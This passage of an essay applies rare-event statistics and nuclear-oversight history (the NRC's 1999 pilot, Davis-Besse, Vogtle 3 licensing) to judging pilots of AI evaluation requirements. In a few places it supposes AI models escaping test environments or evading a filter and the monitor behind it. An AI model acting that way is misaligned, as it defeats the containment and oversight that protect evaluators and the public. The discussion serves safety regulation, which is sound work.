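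A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the repaired software for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to gain high confidence in a fix. A regulator who tightened the containment rules halfway through a pilot would face the same problem. The change might well be right, but the results from the first six months would be for a requirement that no longer existed.

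### Comparing the pilot with a baseline

Lesser incidents happen often enough to compare with a normal year. Suppose developers have, on average, 0.5 incidents a year of some moderately serious kind, and the regulator knows this figure exactly. Five developer-years would then produce 2.5 incidents on average if the requirement changed nothing, and 5 if it doubled the risk. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the possible results look like this:

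| Incidents in the pilot | Chance if the rate is unchanged | Chance if the rate has doubled | Upper limit of the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 21% | 3% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 26% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 21% | 14% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 13% | 18% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 7% | 18% | 4.2 |
| 6 or more | 4% | 38% | 4.7 or higher |

A regulator who wants no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm must wait for six incidents before declaring an increase. If the requirement had doubled the risk, six or more incidents would occur only 38 percent of the time. The other 62 percent of the time, the regulator would report no significant increase. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect, here 38 percent, the *power* of the test, and many researchers aim for 80 percent.

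If a year had two incidents, fewer than the 2.5 expected, the upper limit on the risk would still be about 2.5 times its old level. Even a year with no incidents would not rule out a 20 percent rise.

The non-inferiority test guards against this false reassurance, but a harmless requirement would usually fail it too. With a margin of 2, which allows risk to almost double, the pilot passes only if it has at most one incident. If the requirement changed nothing, that would happen 29 percent of the time. A pilot of a harmless requirement would need about 70 developer-years, or fourteen years at five companies, to have an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 1.5. These figures come from exact Poisson calculations, because the common bell-curve approximation is unreliable for such small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates for driverless cars,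 including RAND's, for relying on that approximation.

All of this assumes that the regulator knows the baseline exactly, which it never will. Kalra and Paddock made the same assumption about human drivers and listed its problems: one year's crashes only estimate the true rate, many crashes go unreported, and the rate changes as cars improve. Suppose the AI regulator's only baseline is the previous year at the same five companies, when there were three incidents. If two occur in the pilot year, the upper limit of the risk ratio is about 4.3 instead of 2.5.

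More data from outside the pilot would help with the uncertain baseline, but only up to a point. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers who have covered billions of miles, and it shows that extending the human record beyond 100 million miles barely narrows the uncertainty. The main constraint is the number of incidents in the smaller group, which for the AI regulator is the pilot.

Changes in the models also make it harder to show that risk has not risen. Waymo pools results from many versions of its software because analyzing each version separately would weaken the statistics. An AI regulator would also have to pool results, but across models whose abilities may differ much more than Waymo's versions do.

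Better monitoring can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. If outside evaluators start reading logs that nobody read the year before, the number of known incidents will probably rise even if the true number falls. A fair comparison would require searching the previous year's logs with the same tools and definition of an incident. Anthropic's search of its old test runs shows that this is possible where a company has kept the records.

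### Forty evaluations at five companies

The limit of 7.2 percent from 40 quiet evaluations assumed that the evaluations were independent. They were not independent if five developers each ran eight of them, because evaluations at one company share staff, software and habits. Eight good results from one company are therefore weaker evidence than eight good results from eight companies.

Statisticians measure this similarity with an *intraclass correlation*, *r*. It is zero if two evaluations at the same company are no more alike than two at different companies, and one if the first evaluation at a company completely predicts the rest. With *m* evaluations per company, *n* evaluations carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

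*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With *n* = 40, *m* = 8 and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 40/3.1, or about 13. Using 13 in the zero-event formula raises the upper limit from 7.2 percent to about 21 percent. The correction is approximate because statisticians developed it for averages, not counts of zero, but the direction and rough size of the change are right.

Running more evaluations at the same companies would add little. Sixteen at each would double the total to 80, but the equivalent number of independent evaluations would rise only from 13 to between 14 and 15, and the limit would fall to 19 percent. Running eight evaluations at each of ten companies would also total 80 and would lower the limit to 11 percent, but there may not be ten frontier developers to recruit.

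Nobody can estimate the correlation well from five companies, so the regulator should show its results for several values. The limit is 12 percent at a correlation of 0.1 and 45 percent at a correlation of 1, where the pilot has effectively five observations. Even these limits assume that the companies are independent of one another, but in 2026 faulty test environments from a single supplier affected several developers.

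### Counting precursors

A pilot that cannot show whether accidents have become more common can still be quite informative about precursors such as near misses, because there are more of them to count. Suppose the five developers normally have 100 near misses a year between them and have 100 again in the pilot year. If the regulator knows the baseline exactly and the events are independent, the upper limit of the risk ratio is 1.18, so the regulator can rule out a rise of more than 18 percent. If the baseline is only the previous year's count, the limit is about 1.26. Clustering would raise both limits.

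By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Waymo (2026) estimates that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. The absence of serious crashes is weak evidence by itself, because it is compatible with a rate 2.5 times the human one. The record on less serious crashes is much stronger evidence that risk has not risen. Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 86 percent fewer in which anyone was hurt, and both differences were statistically significant.

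The company's general claim has some independent support. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81 percent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers.

Lesser crashes are persuasive evidence because roads have a long record of both lesser and fatal crashes, and the same things often cause them. Even so, the link can fail. The relationship is simple:

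accident rate = precursor rate × share of precursors that turn into accidents

A requirement that halves the number of near misses does not improve safety if it also doubles the share that end badly. With AI, that share may rise regardless of the requirement, because a more capable model can do more damage if it escapes a test environment.

The requirement itself can also make the near-miss count a poor guide to the worst risk. Suppose it makes testers block the easy routes out of a test environment. The count would fall because there would be fewer small escapes, but the difficult routes that only the most capable models can find might stay open, leaving the worst risk unchanged. Waymo avoids a related error by counting deaths together with serious injuries. If it counted serious injuries alone, a change that caused deaths but few serious injuries would look safe.

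Serious AI accidents are too rare for the regulator to check statistically whether a precursor rises and falls with them, so it has to justify the precursor by how accidents happen. An agent cannot damage an outside system during a test without first reaching it, so unauthorised connections are a good precursor for that kind of accident. False assurance has no comparable warning sign, because when evaluators miss a dangerous ability, they record an ordinary pass.

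Counts also have to be divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other driverless car companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. It also had to decide what counted as a crash. Of 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged, the researchers judged that only 22 percent were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. An AI pilot would need to record the number and length of test runs and how many people had access, and every company would need to use the same definition of a near miss.

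### Engineering evidence and prior belief

Before a pilot begins, engineers may have good reason to think, for example, that a particular test environment is secure. Bayesian statistics gives a formal way to include such knowledge. The analyst states an initial belief, called a *prior*, and updates it with the pilot's results.

In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* incidents in *b* years. After *x* incidents in *t* further years, the expected rate is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*). Suppose a confident engineer's prior is equivalent to one incident in 100 developer-years, and a sceptic's to one in two. After a pilot of five developer-years with no incidents, the engineer's expected rate falls only from 0.01 to 0.0095, while the sceptic's falls from 0.5 to 0.14. The sceptic's rate is still fifteen times the engineer's, and almost all of that gap comes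 from their different priors.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion for software. To justify a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, one must essentially have believed in that figure before the test. They show that an observer with no prior belief who sees a period without failure can give only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failure. By the same formula, an observer who knew only that five developer-years had passed without an incident would give eight similar developers a 38 percent chance of getting through the next year without one.

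*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) takes a more favourable view of priors, arguing that analysts should use all the information they have when no event has occurred. One reason is that supposedly neutral priors give different results. After 40 evaluations without an incident, two common choices give expected rates of 2.4 percent and 1.2 percent. Another reason is that a cautious upper limit can mislead if it is later treated as an estimate. A regulator who planned for a 7.2 percent incident rate because the pilot had not excluded it might reject a requirement that was almost certainly safe.

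This is a fair objection to relying on the zero-event limit alone, but it makes the source of the prior matter. Thousands of trials of a containment system are evidence for a prior, whereas a prior based on a developer's confidence in its own engineers would let the developer settle the matter before the pilot began. The regulator could ask independent engineers to state their priors in writing beforehand, publish the results under an optimistic and a sceptical one, and treat the question as unsettled if the decision differs between them.

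A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a method of building secure systems has succeeded in all *n* projects so far and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, that is six in seven. They also find that a good track record and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

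### Studying each mechanism directly

If the regulator can test the ways a requirement might cause accidents, it does not have to wait for accidents to happen. It could hire specialists to attack an evaluator's computer systems, plant a fault in a test environment and see whether staff notice, or record how many hours safety researchers spend on compliance. Such experiments can produce more trials in weeks than a pilot would in years.

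Butler and Finelli's calculations show that rapid testing works when a system rarely receives inputs in use. Testing a system that receives ten inputs a second to their one-in-a-billion standard would take over a million years. If the system received one input a month and testers could still try each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. They warn that such slow systems usually take longer to test, so the example overstates how much time rapid testing saves. But some safeguards around AI evaluations are both rarely used and quick to test. Staff could set off an alarm 3,000 times in a rehearsal, even if it should go off only a few times a year in use. If it never failed, the zero-event formula would put its failure rate below one in 1,000.

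The formula still requires the rehearsals to be independent and to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert results from one environment to another. Three thousand scripted break-in attempts may provide little evidence about a model that invents a method nobody scripted. This is a serious limitation because new models are often evaluated to find out whether they can do something unexpected.

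Every argument about a mechanism also rests on assumptions that may be false. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this, which is to treat the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. If engineers put the chance of escape from a properly sealed environment at 0.1 percent and the chance that somebody failed to seal it at 2 percent, the regulator should work with about 2.1 percent. Further analysis of sealed environments would barely lower this figure. In 2026, several tests went wrong because a connection was open when the developer believed it was closed.

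Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives the rate at which they fail together only if their failures are independent. In that case, two safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts would both fail once in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written versions of the same program found a smaller gain in reliability than independence would imply, partly because tasks that one version fails are often hard for the others too. Similarly, a model capable of evading a filter may also be capable of evading the monitor behind it.

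Adding up upper limits errs in the opposite direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits makes the total more pessimistic than intended. For example, if 40 evaluations produced none of eight kinds of incident, each kind would have an upper limit of 7.2 percent, and the eight limits would add up to 58 percent. But since none of the 40 evaluations produced an incident of any kind, the upper limit on the chance of any incident is also 7.2 percent.

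Developers of driverless cars already combine direct study with operating data. Waymo says it uses a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, to decide whether a new version of its software is ready, and then checks that judgment against crash data. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes, which are still too rare for Waymo to measure on the road. However, it comes from the company's own simulation and cannot include new kinds of crash that driverless cars might cause.

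The regulator can also reduce the amount of proof it needs. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a computer's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it being almost perfect. They cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed engineers to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants therefore needed separate safety mechanisms as well. Littlewood and Strigini also favour small changes to designs with a known record, because these create fewer new ways to fail.

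Under these principles, some AI requirements are easier to extend than others. A requirement to let an evaluator read existing records at the developer's offices, with the usual safeguards still running, adds a few risks that the regulator can list and test one by one. A requirement to run the most capable models with their safeguards switched off adds risks that depend on what those models turn out to be able to do. The regulator could reasonably extend the first requirement on modest evidence, but it would need strong evidence about containment to extend the second. A year without accidents at five companies would provide very little of that evidence.

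## The 1999 pilot of reactor oversight in the United States

From 30 May to 27 November 1999, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried a new way of supervising nuclear power plants on 13 reactors at nine sites. It set its criteria for success in advance and asked a panel to judge the results. In April 2000 it extended the system to every operating plant except one. The pilot tested the NRC's own procedure, not the safety of any reactor design, which the NRC examines separately when it licenses a plant.

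### How the new system worked

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) previously graded each plant from 1 to 3 in a report every 12 to 24 months, under a system called the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). *Reactor Oversight Process*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, dates the end of SALP's credibility to March 1996, when *Time* magazine put safety problems at the Millstone plant on its cover. The NRC suspended SALP in late 1998. It wanted a replacement that relied less on inspectors' opinions, showed the reasons for the NRC's actions and focused on the failings most likely to cause an accident.

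The new system divides safety into seven areas, called cornerstones. Three concern the reactor: events that could start an accident, the equipment that would stop one, and the barriers that keep radioactive material in. The other four are emergency preparedness, radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and physical protection against intruders.

The NRC has two sources of information about each area. Plant operators report *performance indicators* (19 in the pilot), such as the number of unplanned shutdowns or the hours for which safety equipment was unavailable. NRC inspectors carry out *baseline inspections*, a minimum programme that every plant receives regardless of its record. The inspectors check the operators' figures and look at matters that no indicator covers, such as engineering design.

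Each indicator is rated green, white, yellow or red, depending on which thresholds its value crosses. Inspectors' findings get a colour too, through a procedure called the significance determination process. An inspector first screens out trivial findings. A plant-specific worksheet then gives a rough estimate of the risk, and a specialist analyses the cases that still look serious. For findings about the reactor, the colour depends on how much the operator's lapse raised the yearly chance of core damage. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, and red means one in ten thousand or more. White and yellow cover the two tenfold steps in between.

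There was an early dispute over whether the risk measure should include planned maintenance. If one pump is broken while a second is out of service for planned maintenance, core damage is more likely than the broken pump alone would make it. The NRC left planned maintenance out of the calculation, because including it would penalise operators for work that the rules allow. It kept the measure that includes maintenance for deciding how urgently to investigate an accident or near miss.

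A table called the *action matrix* then fixes the NRC's response. Its five columns run from normal operation to unacceptable performance.

| Results at the plant | The NRC's response | Used in the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything green | Baseline inspections only; the operator corrects its own minor problems | Yes |
| One or two white results in a broad area of safety | An inspection of how the operator explained and fixed the problem | Yes, twice |
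| One degraded cornerstone, or three white results in a broad area | A larger inspection sample or a focused team inspection | No |
| Several or repeatedly degraded cornerstones, several yellow results, or one red | A broad inspection by a team of specialists | No |
| Unacceptable performance | Formal orders, which can suspend the plant's licence | No |

Plants can have weaknesses that affect many areas at once, such as careless staff or a poor system for correcting known faults. The NRC calls these *cross-cutting issues*. The whole design depends on the assumption that they would eventually push an indicator or an inspection finding past a threshold, so that inspectors could leave minor problems to the operator. If a serious weakness could grow while all indicators and findings stayed green, the new system would respond too late.

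### Nine sites and twenty verdicts

The NRC chose two sites from each of its four regions. It counted the neighbouring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey separately, which brought the total to nine. The other seven were FitzPatrick, Shearon Harris, Sequoyah, Prairie Island, Quad Cities, Fort Calhoun and Cooper. According to the NRC's *Pilot Program*, the sites were a cross section of the industry, with different designs and varying levels of performance. The utilities reported their indicator data voluntarily, supplying two years of past figures in April 1999 and monthly figures from May to November.

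In *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program*, Travers (2000), the NRC's senior manager, asked the commissioners to approve the extension and listed the pilot's objectives. The staff wanted to find out whether the parts of the system worked, to correct serious problems before wider use and, "to the extent possible", to evaluate the system's effectiveness. In Jowell's terms, this was mostly a process pilot.

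The staff set criteria with thresholds for most of these questions. The verdicts come from the panel's final report, which its chairman, Gillespie, circulated within the NRC in *Comments on Revised Reactor Oversight Process*. The report mentions 19 criteria in its introduction but contains 20 verdicts.

| Criterion | Test set in advance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of indicators | Each indicator reported accurately at 8 of 9 sites by the end | Not met |
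| Timeliness of indicators | All data within one business day of the deadline | Met |
| Inspection planning | Schedule issued within four weeks at 8 of 9 sites | Met, for the parts tested |
| Clarity of procedures | Hours for each routine inspection within 25 percent of the average at 8 of 9 sites, plus inspectors' ratings | Not met |
| Inspection effort | Less than under the old programme | Insufficient data |
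| Timeliness of inspection reports | 90 percent within 30 days | Met |
| Scope of baseline inspections | Review of any important risks they failed to cover | Premature to judge |
| Speed of risk ratings | All of the most detailed ratings within 120 days | Not met |
| Accuracy of risk ratings | At least 95 percent correct, with no important finding screened out | Met |
| Timeliness of assessments | Mid-year letter within four weeks at 8 of 9 sites | Met |
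| Use of the action matrix | No more than one departure from it | Met, with little experience beyond the first two columns |
| Consistency between regions | Review of each region's assessments | Met |
| Consistency of enforcement | Review of whether penalties matched risk ratings | Met |
| Public access to data | Online within 30 days for 8 of 9 sites | Not met |
| Time and budget systems | New codes in proper use | Not evaluated |
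| Other information systems | Ready for wider use | Not evaluated |
| Adequate picture of safety | Review of any important lapses that the system missed | Met |
| Clarity and predictability | Views of industry and the public | Met |
| Overall efficiency | Fewer NRC resources needed | Insufficient data |
| Burden on operators | Views of staff, industry and the public | Insufficient data |

The new system therefore met ten criteria and failed four. For the remaining six, the panel had too little evidence or made no evaluation.

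The pilot fell short on accuracy partly because participants were still learning. The NRC changed several definitions during the pilot, and some operators had never collected such figures before. The number of errors fell over the six months, and only a few were large enough to change a colour rating. However, Travers reported that errors at some plants were substantial and lasted for some time. About three-quarters of the inspections to verify the data took place in the last two months, so the evidence arrived late.

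To measure clarity, the staff had assumed that a clear procedure takes about the same time at every site. Hours varied far more than the permitted 25 percent, partly for reasons unrelated to wording. Preparing for bad weather, for example, takes longer at some sites than at others. The inspectors' ratings, from more than 200 feedback forms, were more informative. On average, they judged 63 percent of the procedures clear and easy to use, but only 38 percent to allow enough time.

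Slow risk ratings were a greater weakness, because they affected the most serious findings. Of the pilot's 99 findings, 96 were green and three were white, the more serious rating. The NRC could not settle the ratings of two white findings within 120 days. One needed more engineering analysis, and the other led to a long argument with the operator about the assumptions in its risk model.

### How firm the passes were

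Some of the passes were weaker than they appear in the table. NRC regional offices found early on that they could not issue their mid-year assessment letters within four weeks, so the staff gave them eight. The offices met the new deadline, and the panel recorded the original criterion as met. Five of the nine letters went out on 27 December or later, so the panel could not have had the full set when it made its recommendation, which the NRC (1999) announced on 23 December.

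Inspection reports were mostly on time, but the staff made only 83 percent of the updates to the plants' lists of findings within two weeks, short of their 90 percent target. The panel relied on the improvement towards the end of the pilot. Travers conceded that the baseline inspection programme had missed most of its criteria, but argued that the staff understood some of the reasons and had revised the programme where necessary.

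A review of actual findings turned up no serious problem that the NRC had wrongly rated green, but when the staff tried the worksheets on hypothetical cases, they found that the worksheets could understate the risk. One cause, found by comparison with the operators' own risk models, was that some worksheets left out accidents that begin with the loss of a supporting system, such as control power or cooling water. Six months of real findings had not exposed this flaw because few were serious and none involved the combination of failures that would have revealed it.

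Of the criteria the pilot met, the most important was the first of the four overall ones, which asked whether the system gave reasonable assurance of safe operation. The staff had invited NRC employees, the industry and the public to report serious failings that the new system had missed. Some problems came up, but the panel thought none was grave enough to prevent extension. This is useful evidence about failings people could already see, but nobody could have reported a hidden one. Six months at 13 reactors is also only six and a half reactor-years, so by the zero-event formula even a pilot with no accidents would not rule out a rate of almost one accident every two reactor-years.

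Inspection effort at the pilot plants was lower than in the previous year, but it had also fallen at plants outside the pilot, mainly because fewer plants needed extra attention and the budget had shrunk. The new system used about as much effort as those other plants did, so the drop from the previous year was a misleading measure of its effect. The panel concluded that too many things had varied for a valid comparison, and start-up work at the pilot sites had complicated it further. If the NRC could not isolate the effect on inspectors' hours, which it counted directly, it had little hope of isolating the effect on rare accidents.

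### Why the panel said yes

The panel had 13 members: six NRC managers, five people from the nuclear industry, an official from the state of Illinois and David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists. It was independent of the staff's evaluation, but eleven members came from the regulator or the industry it regulates, and some members had worked on the new system or run pilot plants. The meetings were open, and the panel also heard from nine states and another advocacy group, Public Citizen.

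All the panel members supported extension, though Gillespie noted that they often agreed for different reasons. The panel considered the new framework clearer, more objective and better focused on risk than the old one. It thought the NRC could fix most of the failures, but some fixes had to come first, including better public access to data and a process for handling inaccurate indicators. The panel also argued that only industry-wide use would produce enough data to judge how well the system worked.

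That last argument is persuasive if the system is easy to correct and does little harm in the meantime. Baseline inspections continued at every plant, which limited the danger. However, the NRC was also leaving more minor problems to the operators, and the pilot had not established whether this was safe. A shortage of evidence can justify a larger trial, but only if that trial could produce an unfavourable result.

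Several members attached minority views to the consensus. In one of these, members wrote that the baseline inspections did not explicitly cover some important equipment, including motor-operated valves and electrical breakers. They also criticised the rule that barred inspectors from examining green findings for signs of a wider problem. They thought the pilot was too short to test how robust the inspections were, but still considered the inspections good enough to extend.

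Cross-cutting issues divided the panel most sharply. Some members wanted the NRC to be able to step in when a plant showed serious weaknesses in its management or its handling of known faults, even if no indicator or finding had passed a threshold. They wanted this override in place before the extension, though they conceded that the NRC might abuse it and return to the subjective judgments the new system was meant to end. Other members thought it premature to add such judgments, and wanted the NRC to check first whether cross-cutting issues showed up in the colours as expected.

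The NRC staff largely sided with the second group. Inspectors could describe such weaknesses in their reports and letters, but the NRC would not increase its involvement unless a performance indicator or inspection finding was rated white or worse. A working group would study the question during the first year. This was a defensible way to keep the system predictable, but it left the central assumption in force across the industry before anyone had tested it.

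The NRC may have had little freedom left to reject the new system by the time it decided whether to extend it to all plants. On 18 June 1999, less than three weeks after the pilot began, the commissioners had directed the staff to start using the system in April 2000. The pilot plants stayed in it when the trial ended, and by February the staff were preparing inspection plans for all the others. SALP had already stopped. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2000) records that the commissioners approved the extension on 28 March 2000 "without delay or alteration", provided that the staff first resolved the issues they had listed as necessary.

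The results did change the system. The staff rewrote most of the inspection procedures and gave operators 21 days instead of 14 to report their data. They also dropped an indicator of leakage from the containment building, because plants measured it in different ways and mostly during refuelling. A failed criterion identified a problem to fix before the system was extended, but was not grounds for rejecting the system.

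### What six months could not test

The six-month pilot left parts of the oversight process untested. It was too short to include the annual assessment. When the pilot ended, the NRC was still writing its procedures for responding to accidents and for supervising plants in long shutdowns. No pilot plant shut down for refuelling, so inspectors never used the procedure for refuelling periods, when workers open the reactor and can examine parts that are out of reach during operation. The NRC also left out the part of the security inspection in which a plant demonstrates its defences.

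The pilot plants varied in quality, but none developed serious problems. The staff therefore had no experience with the last three columns of the action matrix, where the NRC's response matters most. Towards the end of the pilot, they held a table-top exercise, applying the new procedures to serious events that had happened at other plants. Travers reported that the procedures led to appropriate responses. Such an exercise can reveal a gap in the rules, but it cannot show whether inspectors would have recognised a deteriorating plant in time, because the participants already know that the event was serious.

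In a survey at the end of the pilot, 94 regional NRC employees thought overall that the system was objective and adequate for safe operation. But they strongly disagreed that it would identify declining performance before safety margins had shrunk significantly. Travers attributed these doubts partly to a lack of experience with problem plants and expected them to fade.

New Jersey officials, who had accompanied several inspections, argued that the indicators had not yet been shown to track plant performance and that the NRC was moving to industry-wide use too soon. They also feared that operators would pay less attention to detail if the regulator ignored problems below a threshold. The NRC staff agreed that the pilot had been too short to tell. According to Travers, their foremost open question was whether the process would "provide adequate assurance that reactor safety is maintained",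 and they thought only broader and longer use could answer it.

Gillespie's panel had taken the same view. Its report lists four goals for the new system: maintaining safety, raising public confidence, making oversight more efficient, and reducing unnecessary burden on operators. The NRC was to judge all four from industry-wide use, and the six-month pilot was not meant to determine whether the new system was at least as safe as the old one.

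### The first year as a second stage

When the NRC extended the new system on 2 April 2000, it called the step "initial" rather than full implementation to signal that the system could still change. The extension covered all of the country's 103 operating reactors except those at D.C. Cook in Michigan, which stayed under the old arrangements while their operator corrected serious problems. The exception was prudent, but the NRC lost an obvious chance to see how the new system handled a troubled plant.

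The staff had to assess the first year and report to the commissioners in June 2001. The original pilot plants were due to go through the first annual assessment in May 2000, a year before the other plants, so that the NRC could correct the procedure in between. A second memorandum from Vietti-Cook (2000), also titled *Staff Requirements*, warned that full-scale use would "inevitably reveal issues that were not exposed in the pilot program". The commissioners expected the staff to make adjustments.

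They also ordered a second panel, which Plisco chaired. *Summary of the Initial Implementation Evaluation Panel Meeting of April 25, 2001* (Plisco, 2001) describes it as a group from several disciplines that would independently monitor the first year. In May 2001 the panel concluded that the new process was a notable improvement on its predecessor and should continue (Plisco, 2001, *Final Report of the Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Evaluation Panel*). It found progress towards all four goals, including maintaining safety.

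This second stage supplied much of what the pilot lacked. It lasted a full yearly cycle and covered almost eight times as many reactors, so problems with the indicators could show up at more plants. It gave the NRC about 100 reactor-years of experience. But even if no serious accident occurred in that year, the true rate could still be about three per 100 reactor-years, far more than any regulator would accept.

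Extending the new system to all reactors also made its effects harder to measure. During the pilot, about 90 reactors remained under the old system and could have served as a comparison, but from April 2000 almost none were left. The NRC planned to monitor industry-wide trends and continue a separate programme that analyses accident precursors. Because these measures did not depend on the new colours, the NRC could use them to check whether safety was improving or declining across the industry. It could not easily use them to determine how much of the change came from the new form of oversight.

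### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, almost two years after the extension, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, even though the plant's performance indicators were green. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in a nozzle and corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through a hole in the top of the vessel.

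The leak had lasted for years, so the corrosion began under the old system, which also missed it. Workers had seen deposits of boric acid during earlier refuelling shutdowns, and rust had clogged filters inside the containment building, but the operator did not trace these signs to their source. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. NRC inspectors knew of some of the signs but did not recognise their importance. The NRC also considered the operator a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

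Several warnings from the pilot applied closely to the leak at Davis-Besse. One indicator measured leakage of water from the reactor's cooling system, with thresholds set as percentages of the legal limit. Travers had told the commissioners that plants normally operated so far below that limit that the indicator would rarely, if ever, leave green. Commenters had said the threshold was too high to give adequate warning. They had also asked the NRC to measure leakage from unknown sources, which was more informative than leakage the operator had already identified. The staff put both questions on the list for the first year. The Davis-Besse leak stayed well below the limit, so even an indicator of leakage from unknown sources would have needed a much lower threshold to detect it.

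The larger failure involved the issue that had divided the first panel. Davis-Besse's operator had not dealt properly with a known problem, and this weakness did not push any indicator past its threshold before the damage was severe. The NRC's regional staff had doubted that the system would catch such a decline in time, and at this plant it did not.

There is no good evidence that a longer pilot would have prevented the miss at Davis-Besse, which was not a pilot site. A full year at the nine pilot sites would probably have included some refuelling shutdowns and tested the inspection procedure for them, but inspectors could have followed it successfully at sound plants without learning that it would fail at Davis-Besse. One missed case does not show that the new system was less safe than the old. It does refute the assumption, which years of green results had not confirmed, that a serious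 weakness would reliably show up in the colours first.

The NRC later rated the failure red. It ordered operators of similar reactors to inspect their vessel lids and strengthened its own inspections for boric acid corrosion. In 2006 it changed the oversight process to take more account of *safety culture*, the habits and priorities that determine how an organisation deals with safety problems. This change gave inspectors a more formal way to pursue the cross-cutting weaknesses that the 1999 panel had disagreed about.

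## How nuclear regulators approve a plant in stages

The NRC licenses each plant separately, as it did with Davis-Besse in the 1970s, long before it changed how it supervises operating reactors. A company chooses a site, builds the reactor, loads the fuel and raises the power in steps, and at some of those steps it must wait for the regulator's approval before continuing. Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia that entered service in 2023, went through the whole sequence.

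### One reactor from site to full power

Southern Nuclear, Vogtle's operator, applied for an early site permit in August 2006. This type of permit settles whether a site is suitable for a reactor, given its earthquake and flood risks and the nearby population, before anyone commits to building one. The NRC granted the permit three years later. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, separately sought certification of its AP1000 design, which any utility can use once it is certified. In February 2012 the NRC's commissioners licensed two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against, arguing that the licence did not take account of the 2011 Fukushima accident.

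Construction began in 2013. By 29 July 2022 Southern Nuclear had reported that the reactor had passed all 398 inspections, tests and analyses listed in its licence, according to POWER Magazine's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*. The NRC reviewed the submissions, did some inspections of its own and allowed the company to load fuel, which it began in October. During tests early in 2023, engineers found and dealt with unexpected vibrations in the cooling system. On 6 March the reactor reached *first criticality*, its first self-sustaining chain reaction. It joined the grid on 1 April and entered commercial service on 31 July.

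The vibrations were found at a good time, before the reactor had built up many *fission products*, the intensely radioactive remains of split atoms that make a reactor accident so dangerous. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, and a core that has never run contains almost no fission products. NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) advises operators to produce as little power as possible during start-up tests, because faults are easier to repair while few fission products have accumulated. It also advises them to order their tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

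| Step | Evidence demanded | Who decides | Harm still possible | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Studies of earthquakes, floods, population and emergency plans | The NRC | No radiation harm yet | Choose another site |
| Design | Analysis of possible accidents, supported by tests | The NRC | None yet, but every copy would share a flaw | Revise the design |
| Construction | A safety analysis of the plant, preliminary or final depending on the route | The NRC | Building accidents and hidden defects | Stop, repair or demolish, at great cost |
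| Fuel loading | Completed inspections and tests of the finished plant | The NRC | An accidental chain reaction | Remove the fresh fuel |
| First criticality | Tests of control rods and instruments with fuel in place | The operator, under its licence | A runaway chain reaction, with few fission products to release | Insert the control rods |
| Low-power tests, up to about 5 percent | Measurements that match the predictions | The operator, under its licence | A limited release of radiation | Shut down, then handle a slightly radioactive plant |
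| Rise to full power, often at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent | Satisfactory results at each level | The operator, with NRC inspectors watching | Increasingly severe, up to a full-scale accident | Shut down and keep cooling the fuel |

Engineers can do some tests only when the reactor is running, such as checking how the main steam valves close against a high flow or how the plant responds when its turbine suddenly loses its entire electrical load. The last steps can therefore still produce unexpected results, and by then an accident would do the most damage.

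A reactor also gives off more heat after a shutdown if it has been running at higher power. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products keep giving off heat. Vogtle 3 produces 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power. Just after a shutdown from that level, its fuel would still give off more than 200 megawatts, and an hour later about 50, so the fuel can melt if it loses cooling even after the chain reaction has stopped. After a shutdown from 5 percent power, the fuel would initially give off about 11 megawatts at most.

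Even low-power tests leave radioactive material behind. The Shoreham plant in New York never entered commercial service, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. It ran at no more than 5 percent of full power in the 1980s, but its owners still had a radioactive plant to dismantle.

### Where regulators place the hold points

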